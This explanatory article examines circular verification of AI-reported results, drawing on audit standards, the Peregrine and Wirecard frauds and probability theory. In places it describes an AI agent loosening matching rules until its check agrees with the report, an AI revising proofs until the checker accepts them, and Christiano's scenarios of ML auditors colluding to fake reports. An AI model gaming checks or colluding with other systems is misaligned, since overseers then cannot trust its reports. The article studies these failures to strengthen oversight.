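# Circular verification: when AI-generated data is used to check AI-reported results

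## How a cross-check becomes circular

Circular verification means checking a report against a source that depends on the report, on its author, or on the same causes of error. Such a check may agree with the report whether or not the report is true. The problem is older than computers. Journalists and intelligence analysts call one form of it circular reporting, in which a single piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several confirmations. Two witnesses who agree on a story before they speak to anyone else amount to one witness, and two instruments that share a faulty power supply can show the same wrong reading. With AI, the same kind of system now produces both the results and much of the material that people would use to check them.

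The more output AI produces, the more likely it is that machines will also check it. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository, and only about 42% of the main results came with a version that proof-checking software could verify. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect software, and increasingly AI agents that call that software, to do any checking of such output. Similarly, an organisation that lets a machine write a hundred thousand accounts or case files is unlikely to pay people to read them all.

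A *reported outcome* is a claim about what happened in the world, made by the person or system whose work is being judged. A *cross-check* is a second source that someone compares with the reported outcome to see whether the report is true. *Reconciliation* is a cross-check that matches two sets of records of the same events, item by item, and explains every difference, as when a shop compares its own cash book with the bank's statement. A *false pass* is a cross-check that confirms a false report. A sound check can give a false pass through bad luck, but a circular check would pass the report whether or not it was true.

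### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. An AI system runs a job-placement programme. It interviews applicants, introduces them to employers, and adds a line to a placement ledger each time it counts someone as placed. At the end of the year it reports 100,000 placements. The programme's oversight board then receives three confirmations. An AI agent has reconciled the ledger with payroll records and found that nearly all the entries match. A data vendor's AI has estimated employment from web profiles, and its figures for the towns where the programme operates have risen roughly in line with the reported placements. A third AI has read all this and written a two-page summary that calls the result well supported.

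The board appears to have three pieces of support for one claim, but it may have fewer, depending on where the inputs to each piece came from.

Payroll looks like the best of the three, and real job programmes treat it that way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 26-16, Change 1* (2025) makes wage records the primary source for verifying whether people who leave the main federally funded programmes have found work. Employers file these records every quarter for unemployment insurance, and states match them against participants' Social Security numbers. The records arrive months late and leave out soldiers, federal employees and the self-employed. To fill the gaps, the department accepts supplements such as pay stubs, signed letters from employers, participants' answers to a follow-up call, and case notes in which programme staff record what an employer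 told them. A state that does not use supplements must count an unmatched person as not employed. So even in a careful system run by people, some evidence comes from outside the programme and some passes through its staff. The same is true for the reconciling agent in the example. It compares the ledger with an employer's payroll file, which the placement system did not make, but if there is no such file, it uses case notes that the placement system wrote.

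The vendor also has a real counterpart. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes monthly US employment figures built from over 100 million online professional profiles, and its *Public Labor Statistics* (2026) shows that the series was still being published in October 2026. Because people are slow to update their profiles, a model predicts the hires and departures that the profiles will eventually show. The model also takes account of known events, such as layoffs and hiring surges. This is a sensible correction for delay, but in the invented case it could make the check circular. If news of the 100,000 placements reaches the vendor as a hiring surge, the estimate rises because of the report it is meant to test. The design allows this, but it is not a known fault of the real series. The check could also become circular if the placement system offered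 to update applicants' profiles, because the vendor would then be counting the system's own entries.

The summary draws only on the ledger, the reconciliation and the vendor's chart, so it adds no evidence.

### Three ways a check fails

In the *common source* case, the check takes its content from the report. The board summary is a complete example and the case notes are a partial one, since they contaminate only the entries for which the agent found no payroll file. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with conversational AI, argues that a second view of the same data is a meaningful check only if it is derived separately and shares no intermediate results with the first. Even then, agreement shows consistency rather than correctness, so the study recommends keeping the source data and calculations in view. Few of its participants would have noticed a missing check,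 since the researchers saw only 3 attempts to verify data across 60 sessions. A board with an accountant on it might do better, but not if it receives only the summary.

A human reviewer's check can also depend on the AI result it is meant to test. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. An official who reads "98% matched" before sampling a few files, for example, already knows the machine's result when checking them.

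*Correlated errors.* A report and its check can be wrong together even if no information passes between them. Suppose the programme's contract defines a placement as a person who has started work, but the wording is loose enough to misread, and the placement system counts accepted offers. The reconciling agent reads the same contract and makes the same mistake. Employers in this example open a payroll record when a candidate accepts, so the agent finds a record for each accepted offer and counts a match, even for people who never turned up on their first day. The payroll data are real and came from outside, but both systems wrongly treat an accepted offer as a placement.

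Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim* (what the author states), the *artefact* (what someone actually runs) and the *verdict* (what the tool reports). In the example, the claim is that 100,000 people started work, the artefact is a matching script, and the verdict is a match rate. Good software ensures that the verdict follows from the artefact, but it does not ensure that the artefact tests the claim. A second AI that misreads the claim in the same way as the first will agree with it. Eigner and colleagues therefore do not accept agreement among AI systems, even a whole council of models, as evidence that a check addressed the claim its author meant. The danger grows if each new tool starts from a translation of the previous tool's code, because one misreading then spreads to all of them.

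Whether two systems err on the same cases depends on the pair, so an agent that is an excellent check on a programme run by people might be a poor check on this one. Ghanem lists what two AI roles can have in common: training data, the underlying model, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the verification method, and the standard used for the check. Buying the second system from another company removes only part of the overlap, because companies train on much of the same public material.

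The cost of such overlap has a simple form, which Ghanem takes from earlier work on software versions that fail on the same inputs. Let *b* be the chance that the placement system makes a false entry in a given case, and *t* the chance that the agent misses a false entry in that case. If nothing except the difficulty of the case links the two, the share of cases in which a false entry gets through is

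P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for one system are hard for the other. Some made-up numbers show how much the last term can matter. Say that 10,000 of the 100,000 entries are hard cases, where the offer was in doubt until the last moment. The placement system gets half of these wrong, which gives 5,000 false entries, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The agent would miss half of the false entries in hard cases and none in easy ones, so its average miss rate is 5%. Anyone who multiplies the averages will expect 250 false placements to survive the check. In fact 2,500 do, because the agent is weak exactly where the errors are. How strongly the errors of real models overlap is a matter for measurement. Ghanem cites results on pairs of models that point this way, but labels the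 broader claim, that AI systems drawn from one stock fail together across building, defending and testing, a hypothesis.

The system under test, or an agent working on its behalf, can also write the check or tune it until it matches the report. Imagine that the agent's first run matches 71,000 of the 100,000 entries. It has instructions to resolve differences, so it investigates the mismatches. Employers trade under several names, so it allows near matches on the name. Some people start late, so it widens the date window from 30 days to 120. Staffing agencies pay workers on behalf of their clients, so it accepts a payroll entry from any employer. Now 98,000 match. Each change had a decent reason, and some of the added matches are surely genuine. But the last rule also admits people who kept the job they already had, and the agent stopped loosening the rules only when the two sides agreed,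 so it was fitting the check to the report that the check was supposed to test.

The same loop occurs in formal mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, but an author's prose must first be translated into its language. Drawing on work by Bastounis and colleagues, Eigner and colleagues describe how an AI judged only by whether Lean accepts its translation keeps revising that translation until Lean does. This rewards the AI for replacing the author's argument as much as for translating it. Lean correctly accepts the final proof, but the statement it proves may differ slightly from the one in the paper.

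Circular verification does more damage when the check also guides learning. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that AI agents write to judge other agents' solutions, in a setting where agents can generate both the training tasks and the functions that verify them. A solver needs to find only one valid answer, but a verifier must accept every valid answer and reject every invalid one. A faulty verifier can repeatedly reward the same violation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that a system optimising against its own judge can likewise raise a score that does not track quality. The survey found nine systems that close the whole research loop. Seven closed it with a mechanical or executable test, and one relied on its authors' claims. Only one, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language models, had been externally validated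 by a physical experiment. The other eight are not necessarily wrong, and an executable test can be a good one, but the count suggests that validation outside the computer is rare.

These faults can occur without anyone lying. The third AI can summarise its documents faithfully, the agent that misreads the contract can apply its reading consistently, and the agent that relaxes its matching rules is following its instructions. Screening the systems for dishonesty would therefore not fix any of the three faults. Anyone who does want to deceive can also exploit them, and two well-known stories about advanced AI are about what happens then.

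### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over a short time, and machine learning (ML) makes it far more powerful. ML will therefore do more to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and more to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources. In his example, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but end up surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into believing that they have had an impact. The investors are in the same position as the board in the placement example, except that Christiano's advisors have learned to produce the belief.

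He argues that people can repair the measures for a while, until the repairs become too complex for human reasoning and themselves depend on trial and error against some measurable target. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The essay's second half applies the same reasoning to defences against systems that seek influence. If those defences have to be automated, they will also be ML systems, subject to the same pressure as the systems they monitor.

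Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a future in which ML systems run factories and invest in companies using complicated forecasts and ML-generated audits. In one early accident, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent quarterly report that corresponds to no actual revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising systems whenever a later correction exposes a false audit, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. But machines also build and deploy the new sensors, and each repair trains systems to avoid anything that would later *look* bad. Eventually people can learn whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another ML system, whose judgements have also been optimised to keep problems from appearing. Even taking the factory apart does not help, because people cannot understand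 what they find.

That factory has all three faults. Its auditors share its interest in a good report, they were trained by the same methods, and years of correction have made the measurements track the appearance of success. After the early accidents, the machines don't need to collude explicitly. In reply to readers, Christiano said that he did not picture the machines as all on one team and had no strong view on whether they coordinate explicitly, but that many of them would do better in a world where humans are deluded.

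This is a scenario, not a forecast. Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, turns out harder than the author expects, society copes more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It assumes that ML works well enough over long horizons that nobody can compete without it, and it moves at a pace he found a bit fast. It also assumes that systems trained to make things look good to people keep exactly that goal instead of acquiring another, which he called one of the least realistic parts. *What failure looks like* includes a similar warning that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

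One reader asked why no inspector system would earn a large reward by exposing the fraud. Christiano conceded that if humans could understand the evidence, they would train some systems to explain the risks to them, with little need for open conflict between machines. His story therefore requires evidence that humans can't understand or that would cost too much to test by experiment. He listed this as one of the ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

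## What independence means in financial auditing

Financial auditors faced the problem of circular checks long before AI. The company under audit keeps most of the records that the auditor examines, and it usually picks and pays the auditor too. To deal with this, the profession sets separate requirements for the auditor and for the information the auditor uses.

*Auditor independence* means that the auditor has no interest in the result and does not depend on the party being audited. The accounting profession's international code of ethics distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the auditor's actual ability to reach a conclusion without being influenced by pressure or self-interest. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that ability. An auditor who owns shares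 in a client lacks independence in appearance, even if the shares have no effect on the auditor's judgment. Most of the detailed rules concern appearance because nobody can inspect a state of mind. For instance, they forbid auditors to hold shares in a client or to audit books that they kept themselves.

*Evidence independence* means that the party under audit neither produced nor handled the information used in the check. Even an auditor with perfect integrity can lack it. Suppose the board of the job-placement programme hires an accounting firm that has never worked for the programme and has no stake in it. If the firm asks for proof of 500 placements and receives 500 case notes that the placement system wrote, its evidence is still not independent.

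A person with a stake in the result can also collect independent evidence. Suppose the programme's finance director, whose bonus rises with the number of placements, looks up 500 employers in a public directory, phones them and asks who started work. The employers' answers are independent of the placement system, but the director might record a vague answer as a yes or leave out employers who said no. The board could correct for the director's interest if it could listen to recordings of all 500 calls. Reading the 500 case notes carefully would not make them an independent check, because everything in them came from the placement system.

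### How auditors rank evidence

Two sets of standards govern most audits of large companies. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and its standard on evidence is AS 1105. Most other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), whose equivalent standard is ISA 500. The two evidence standards give nearly the same general rules about which evidence deserves more trust.

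| More reliable | Less reliable | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a source independent of the company | Evidence only from inside the company | AS 1105 and ISA 500 |
| Internal information under effective controls | Internal information under weak controls | AS 1105 and ISA 500 |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | AS 1105 and ISA 500 |
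| Original documents | Copies and scans | AS 1105 and ISA 500 |
| Written evidence | Oral evidence | ISA 500 |

AS 1105's rule about outside sources requires a source to be "knowledgeable" as well as independent, as quoted in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023). A company's landlord, for example, would not meet this condition for the company's sales figures, because the landlord is independent of them but knows nothing about them.

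These rules rank evidence by its source and how it reached the auditor, not by how convincing it looks. A bank statement that the client hands to the auditor has a good source, because a bank produced it, but a weaker route, because it passed through the client's hands. In 2024, the PCAOB amended AS 1105 to address this problem for electronic information. When a company supplies data that it received from outside, the auditor must now find out where the data came from and how the company handled them, and must test either whether the company changed them or whether its controls over them work. In the placement example, a payroll file would need such a test if it reached the reconciling agent through the placement system's own database, but not if the employer sent it straight to the auditor.

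The drug company McKesson & Robbins reported inventories and customer debts that did not exist, and its independent auditors, who did not write to the customers, missed the fraud. According to the SEC notice, the American auditing profession responded in 1939 by requiring auditors to confirm such debts directly with customers. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who skipped this step had to disclose that in the audit report.

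### A bank confirmation, step by step

A confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor about a particular account or transaction. For example, if a company reports $40 million in a bank account, the bank can reply directly to the auditor about the balance. The current American rules for confirmations are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which covers audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

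The auditor selects which accounts to confirm. If the company could choose, it would offer the accounts that really hold money. The auditor should base the selection on how the company manages its cash and on how its arrangements with outside parties actually work, which may differ from how the contracts describe them.

The auditor can state the balance in the request and ask the bank whether it agrees, or can send a blank form and ask the bank to fill in the figure. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may give more reliable evidence but may also get fewer replies, since it asks for more work. A clerk can tick "agree" beside $40 million without opening the account, but a clerk who writes the figure on a blank form has probably looked it up, unless someone supplied it.

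Auditors can also send a negative request, which asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. This produces much weaker evidence, because silence may mean that the recipient agrees, that the letter was lost, or that the recipient didn't bother to reply. Auditors may not rely on negative requests alone.

The auditor then decides whom to ask. The recipient must know about the account, and the auditor must consider anything that could affect the recipient's motives or impartiality towards the company. The auditor must also make sure that the address is right. One of the frauds described below depended on a wrong address.

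According to the SEC notice, the auditor posts or emails the request to the bank without involving company staff, and asks the bank to reply directly to the auditor's office or email address. If the bank replies to anyone else, the auditor must ask it to send the answer again, directly to the auditor. If no direct answer arrives, the auditor must treat the bank as not having replied, even if the auditor has received the bank's letter through someone else.

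The rule is strict because a company that can open the envelope can also change the letter. An honest and competent bank won't write "$40 million" if the account is empty, so a letter straight from the bank with that figure on it is good evidence that the money exists. If the company had a chance to change the letter, the auditor could receive the same figure whether or not the money exists. Most companies would pass the letter on untouched, but the auditor can't tell an untouched letter from a good forgery, and the dishonest companies the procedure is meant to catch are the most likely to alter it.

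When the reply arrives, the auditor looks for signs of interception. The PCAOB gives three examples: the reply comes from an address other than the one on the request, it doesn't identify the sender, or nothing in it shows that it answers this particular request. If the bank reports $31 million instead of $40 million, the auditor must find out whether the accounts are wrong, the company's controls have failed, or both. This generally involves looking at information from outside the company, since an explanation from its own finance department would not usually be enough.

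If the bank never replies, or replies only by telephone, the auditor follows up and then uses other procedures, such as viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website. For money that customers owe, the auditor can look at later payments and shipping documents, although the company often supplies these itself. The PCAOB accepts such indirect evidence for customer debts if experience shows that asking directly is not feasible. For a significant risk, however, the auditor must tell the company's audit committee that the direct evidence is missing.

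Many banks now answer auditors only through an electronic intermediary. The auditor has to check that the intermediary's safeguards against interception work, and whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the intermediary or has a contract that gives it some power over it. If it could, the auditor may not use that intermediary. As with replies sent by post, the purpose is to keep the company from interfering with communication between the bank and the auditor.

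Phishing makes direct contact less effective in practice. The SEC notice reports that many financial institutions and other companies now advise their customers not to answer unsolicited letters about their accounts, and an auditor's request looks like one. This precaution against fraud also makes it harder to get independent evidence about fraud.

In both of the following cases, auditors obtained written confirmations that were worthless. Neither audit was subject to the 2023 version of AS 2310, so the cases test the reasoning behind the rule, not compliance with it.

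### Peregrine: the wrong address

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, that held money for thousands of customers. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, tried to kill himself in July 2012 and left a signed confession, which federal prosecutors quoted in their criminal complaint. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the next day, alleging that the firm had claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money at a bank where it had about $5 million. Wasendorf pleaded guilty and received a 50-year prison sentence.

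Wasendorf explained in his confession how he got around the checks. He was the only person at the firm who saw the real bank statements. Within hours of receiving them, he made counterfeits on a computer and passed these to his accounting department. When auditors and regulators began writing to banks for confirmation, he rented a post office box in the bank's name and printed its address on the counterfeit statements. The auditors posted their forms to the address on the statements. Wasendorf collected the forms, typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted them back.

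In this case the auditor had selected the account, sent the request and received the reply without any visible help from the company. None of the PCAOB's three signs of interception would have appeared, because the reply came from the address on the request, carried a signature and was on the auditor's own form. The process had failed earlier, when the auditor used the client's information to choose the address.

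Taking the bank's address from its own website or a public register would have defeated the scheme, as would contacting the bank through a service that had independently verified its identity. The fraud collapsed as the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, was moving its checks to such an electronic service. Wasendorf also wrote in his confession that he had learned to fake online bank statements and that the regulators accepted them. A printout of a bank's web page supplied by the client is still evidence from the client, even if it looks like the page an auditor would see by logging in to the bank's site.

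Any check on the placement programme could go wrong in the same way. If an auditor bypasses the reconciling agent and emails the employers at addresses taken from the placement ledger, the placement system has still determined who answers. It may even have created the mailbox for an employer that exists only in the ledger. The auditor needs to get the addresses from an independent source, such as a register of companies.

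### Wirecard: the wrong witness

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the country's leading share index. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets. Four days later Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency that week. In 2022 a Munich court declared the company's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

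Wirecard had said that a trustee held the cash on its behalf in bank accounts in Asia. For several years the trustee was a small corporate-services firm in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly for more than three years about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion, and had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors later charged the trustee firm's director with falsifying letters that said the firm held large sums for Wirecard.

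By the time of the 2019 audit, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, under a new trustee. Both banks said that the documents with their names on them were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money appeared to have entered the country's financial system.

The trustee was a poor witness to Wirecard's balance, although a trustee's letter seems, on a quick reading, to satisfy the rule about independent sources. A trustee is a real third party with an office outside the company, and its letter can reach the auditor without passing through the client, so no false address was needed. But this trustee worked under an arrangement with Wirecard, which gave the auditor reason to ask about its motives, and it could only relay a balance that the bank would have known first hand. The bank might have needed the trustee's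 permission to answer, since the account would have been in the trustee's name, but even a refusal would have been informative.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies and banks. Earlier, a special investigator for the German parliament had criticised EY for relying on the word of Wirecard's managers on key questions.

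The two frauds defeated different parts of the procedure. Peregrine's auditors tried to contact the right source but reached an impostor, while Wirecard's auditors reached the source they intended but had chosen the wrong one. An honest auditor with a large staff could have made either mistake, so neither implies that the auditor had a stake in the fraud. Both audits lacked evidence independence, which more auditor independence would not have supplied.

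### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good experimental evidence on the other kind of independence. Large industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

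The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a treatment group for two years, and the rest carried on as before. Plants in the treatment group no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee instead of the plant paying a negotiated one. Independent engineers visited a random selection of the plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings were to those of the back-checks.

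Audits under the old system missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern unlikely to occur by chance.

Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so it is unlikely that the treatment group simply had better or more honest auditors. Plants in the treatment group also cut their average pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had been polluting most.

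The problem with the status quo was the auditor's interest in keeping the client. Evidence was available, since an auditor with a working instrument could have measured the smoke directly and the plant could not have changed the reading. The checkers at Peregrine had the opposite problem. They had every reason to want the truth but no independent information.

We can't tell from the experiment which change produced the effect. Every plant in the treatment group had a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor whose readings might be back-checked, and the accuracy bonus was introduced for the whole group in the second year. Random assignment and central payment free the auditor from the client. Back-checks create a second set of readings that the auditor does not control, which would deter false reporting even by an auditor who still wanted to please the plant. Back-checks alone might have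 produced most of the effect, or they might have achieved little while plants could still dismiss a truthful auditor. Testing the changes separately would have required several treatment groups and a larger sample.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants on the basis of honest reports. The result concerns human auditors, who depend on fees for their living. An AI checker collects no fee, but the company that runs the placement programme could try several checkers and keep the one whose results it liked, which is roughly how Gujarat's plants had chosen their auditors.

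### What the 2026 draft of ISA 500 would change

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, is revising its rules on evidence. It published a draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026), in August, and comments are due by 15 December 2026. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, sets out the main changes, with paragraph references, in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

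The draft would mainly increase the work an auditor must do. The auditor would have to *evaluate* whether information is relevant and reliable, rather than just *consider* it, as the present standard requires. Under a new paragraph 13, an auditor who judges information to be reliable would have to support that judgement by testing the controls over the information or carrying out some other procedure. Information would count as audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it.

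The draft lists five attributes for judging reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. AUASB stresses that they are not a checklist. The auditor decides which of them matter for the purpose of the procedure, and also considers the source of the information. The auditor would still have to evaluate the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, as now. According to the draft's explanatory material, this category includes outside information that the company has processed or taken into its own systems. It would therefore include the payroll file that arrives through the placement system's database, even though the file originally comes from an employer.

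The IAASB also proposes to remove wording in ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's general duties, that lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. Auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document, so the effect would depend on how they judge which documents matter. In a companion draft on how auditors respond to risk, the board proposes to bar procedures that favour evidence agreeing with the company or leave out evidence contradicting it. The reconciling agent in the placement example would probably have breached that requirement, because it loosened its matching rules until the two sides agreed.

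None of the changes that AUASB summarises is a rule specifically for AI-generated information. This is consistent with the policy stated in IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which is to write principles instead of rules for particular technologies. An auditor would have the same duty to evaluate case notes whether a clerk or a language model had written them. Several of the proposals deal with technology in general. An appendix to the draft gives guidance on using technological tools to obtain evidence, and the board would also amend its quality management standards to cover such tools. The companion draft on risk widens the definition of the tests that look for misstatements, to leave room for future techniques, and discusses how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. That consistency matters for AI because auditors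 have traditionally tested an automated control only a few times, on the assumption that a program always treats the same input the same way, which a language model may not do.

A general rule has an advantage because any list of AI products would be out of date before the standard took effect, but it leaves much to the auditor's judgment. Checking authenticity helps detect a forged bank letter, for example, but an AI-written reconciliation can be authentic, meaning that the agent did produce it, and still repeat the ledger's mistakes. Accuracy is probably the most relevant attribute in that case, and an auditor would have to test it against something other than the ledger.

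Outside data are harder to assess. In the placement example, the vendor's employment estimate comes from a separate company with no stake in the programme, but it might rise because news of the 100,000 placements had reached the vendor's model. Although an auditor could treat that as a problem of bias or credibility, the five attributes don't include independence from the claim being tested, so the auditor would have to think to check for it. If the vendor's methods were secret, checking might also be impossible.

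The draft would add no specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, and AUASB lists this among the positions on which the IAASB wants comments. The changes would apply to audits of periods beginning at least 18 months or so after final approval, which means 2028 at the earliest. The IAASB plans to review a draft revision of ISA 505, the standard on confirmations, in December 2026 and, if it approves the text, to open a consultation in February 2027. The UK's Financial Reporting Council has already issued guidance on a separate matter, auditors' own use of AI.

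## What agreement between dependent checks is worth

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. A traveller who is unsure of a train time may picture a page of the timetable, but that picture can't confirm the first memory unless it can itself be tested for correctness. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind this: "justification consists in appealing to something independent."

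An account from a second reporter who went to the scene is strong confirmation of a newspaper story, but a second copy of the same newspaper adds none. Most cross-checks of AI output fall somewhere between the two. Auditing standards rank such evidence by quality, and probability theory can quantify the differences.

### The value of a pass

Suppose a quarter of the entries in the placement ledger are false, and a check passes 95% of the true entries and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 entries, 71,250 of the 75,000 true ones pass, and so do 5,000 of the 25,000 false ones. An entry that passes this check once therefore has a 6.6% chance of being false (5,000 out of 76,250).

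Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of true after a pass = odds of true before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false),

where P(pass | true) means the probability of a pass given that the entry is true. The odds start at 3 to 1. The ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a pass raises them to 14.25 to 1.

Now add a second check with the same pass rates. Its value depends on *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, the answer of one source says nothing further about the answer of the other. Write A for "the entry is true", and E₁ and E₂ for "the first check passes it" and "the second check passes it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the condition as two equations:

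P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

If both hold, the second pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 68 to 1. In the ledger, the second check catches 4,000 of the 5,000 false entries that the first check missed. But if the second check only looks up the first one's result, it passes all 5,000. A check that copies the ledger passes every entry, true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

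| Evidence about an entry | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The ledger alone | 25% |
| A pass from a check copied from the ledger | 25% |
| One pass from a working check | 6.6% |
| That pass, and another from a check that repeats it | 6.6% |
| That pass, and another from a check that repeats it for a random half of the entries | 4.1% |
| Two conditionally independent passes | 1.5% |

A board that hears only "two checks passed it" can't tell which of the last three rows applies.

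The second check is useful because its result can differ from the first. If a conditionally independent check fails an entry that the first one passed, the chance that the entry is false rises from 6.6% to 53%, which is high enough to justify phoning the employer. If the second check always repeats the first result, it can't identify which entries need that call.

Two good checks will often agree because both respond to the truth, so frequent agreement is not itself a sign of dependence. In this example, the results of the two independent checks have a correlation of 0.58 across all entries, but zero among the true entries alone and among the false entries alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a study of repeated judgements by language models, shows how pooling the two groups can mislead. When it pooled correct and incorrect items,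 two models that reason by default appeared to have much more correlated judgements than the others, but the difference disappeared once the calculation held the truth fixed.

Conditional independence can be hard to obtain. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that advisers who have not communicated may come close to it, as may algorithms that use different design principles or separate sources of information. Engineers had already found a reason why even these conditions might not be enough to produce it.

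### Why separately built systems fail together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software such as flight control programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Redundant hardware worked well because two parts rarely wear out at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether separately written programs would also fail independently.

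Their model starts with a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on it. An easy input has a low θ and a hard one a high θ. Pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them. The chance that both versions fail on a given *x* is θ(*x*)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs that arrive in use:

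P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Assuming independence gives only the squared mean, which leaves out the variance of difficulty. Since a variance can't be negative, the independent estimate is never too high, and it is right only if every input is equally hard. The covariance formula in the first section covers two systems with different strengths and weaknesses. When both systems come from the same population, that covariance becomes a variance.

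Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins do not affect each other, but their results are correlated because they share a condition.

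With a larger spread in difficulty the gap becomes serious. Suppose that 90% of false placement entries are easy to detect, so that a checking system misses 1% of them, and that 10% are hard, so that it misses 60%. The average miss rate is 6.9%. Two independent systems would both miss 0.069², or about 0.5%, of false entries. Two systems that face the same easy and hard entries both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%.

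That is more than seven times as many. When the first system misses an entry, the second also misses it 52% of the time, because the first miss is a strong sign that the entry is hard.

Majority voting can do worse than a single system. With the same numbers, three systems voting together get 6.5% of the false entries wrong, slightly better than one system. Five get 6.8% wrong and seven get 7.1% wrong, both worse than one system, and the rate climbs towards 10% as more are added. Adding voters nearly eliminates errors on easy entries, but most voters are wrong on hard entries, so a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer there. Eckhardt and Lee derived the general result that, with enough versions, the vote fails on every input that more than half the population of versions gets wrong. Flagging an entry when any one system rejects it would avoid this problem but would also flag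 more true entries.

Eckhardt and Lee gave an illustration in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Five versions voting together would then reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. They chose these figures because they seemed reasonable, and said that real data on how difficulty varies across inputs did not yet exist.

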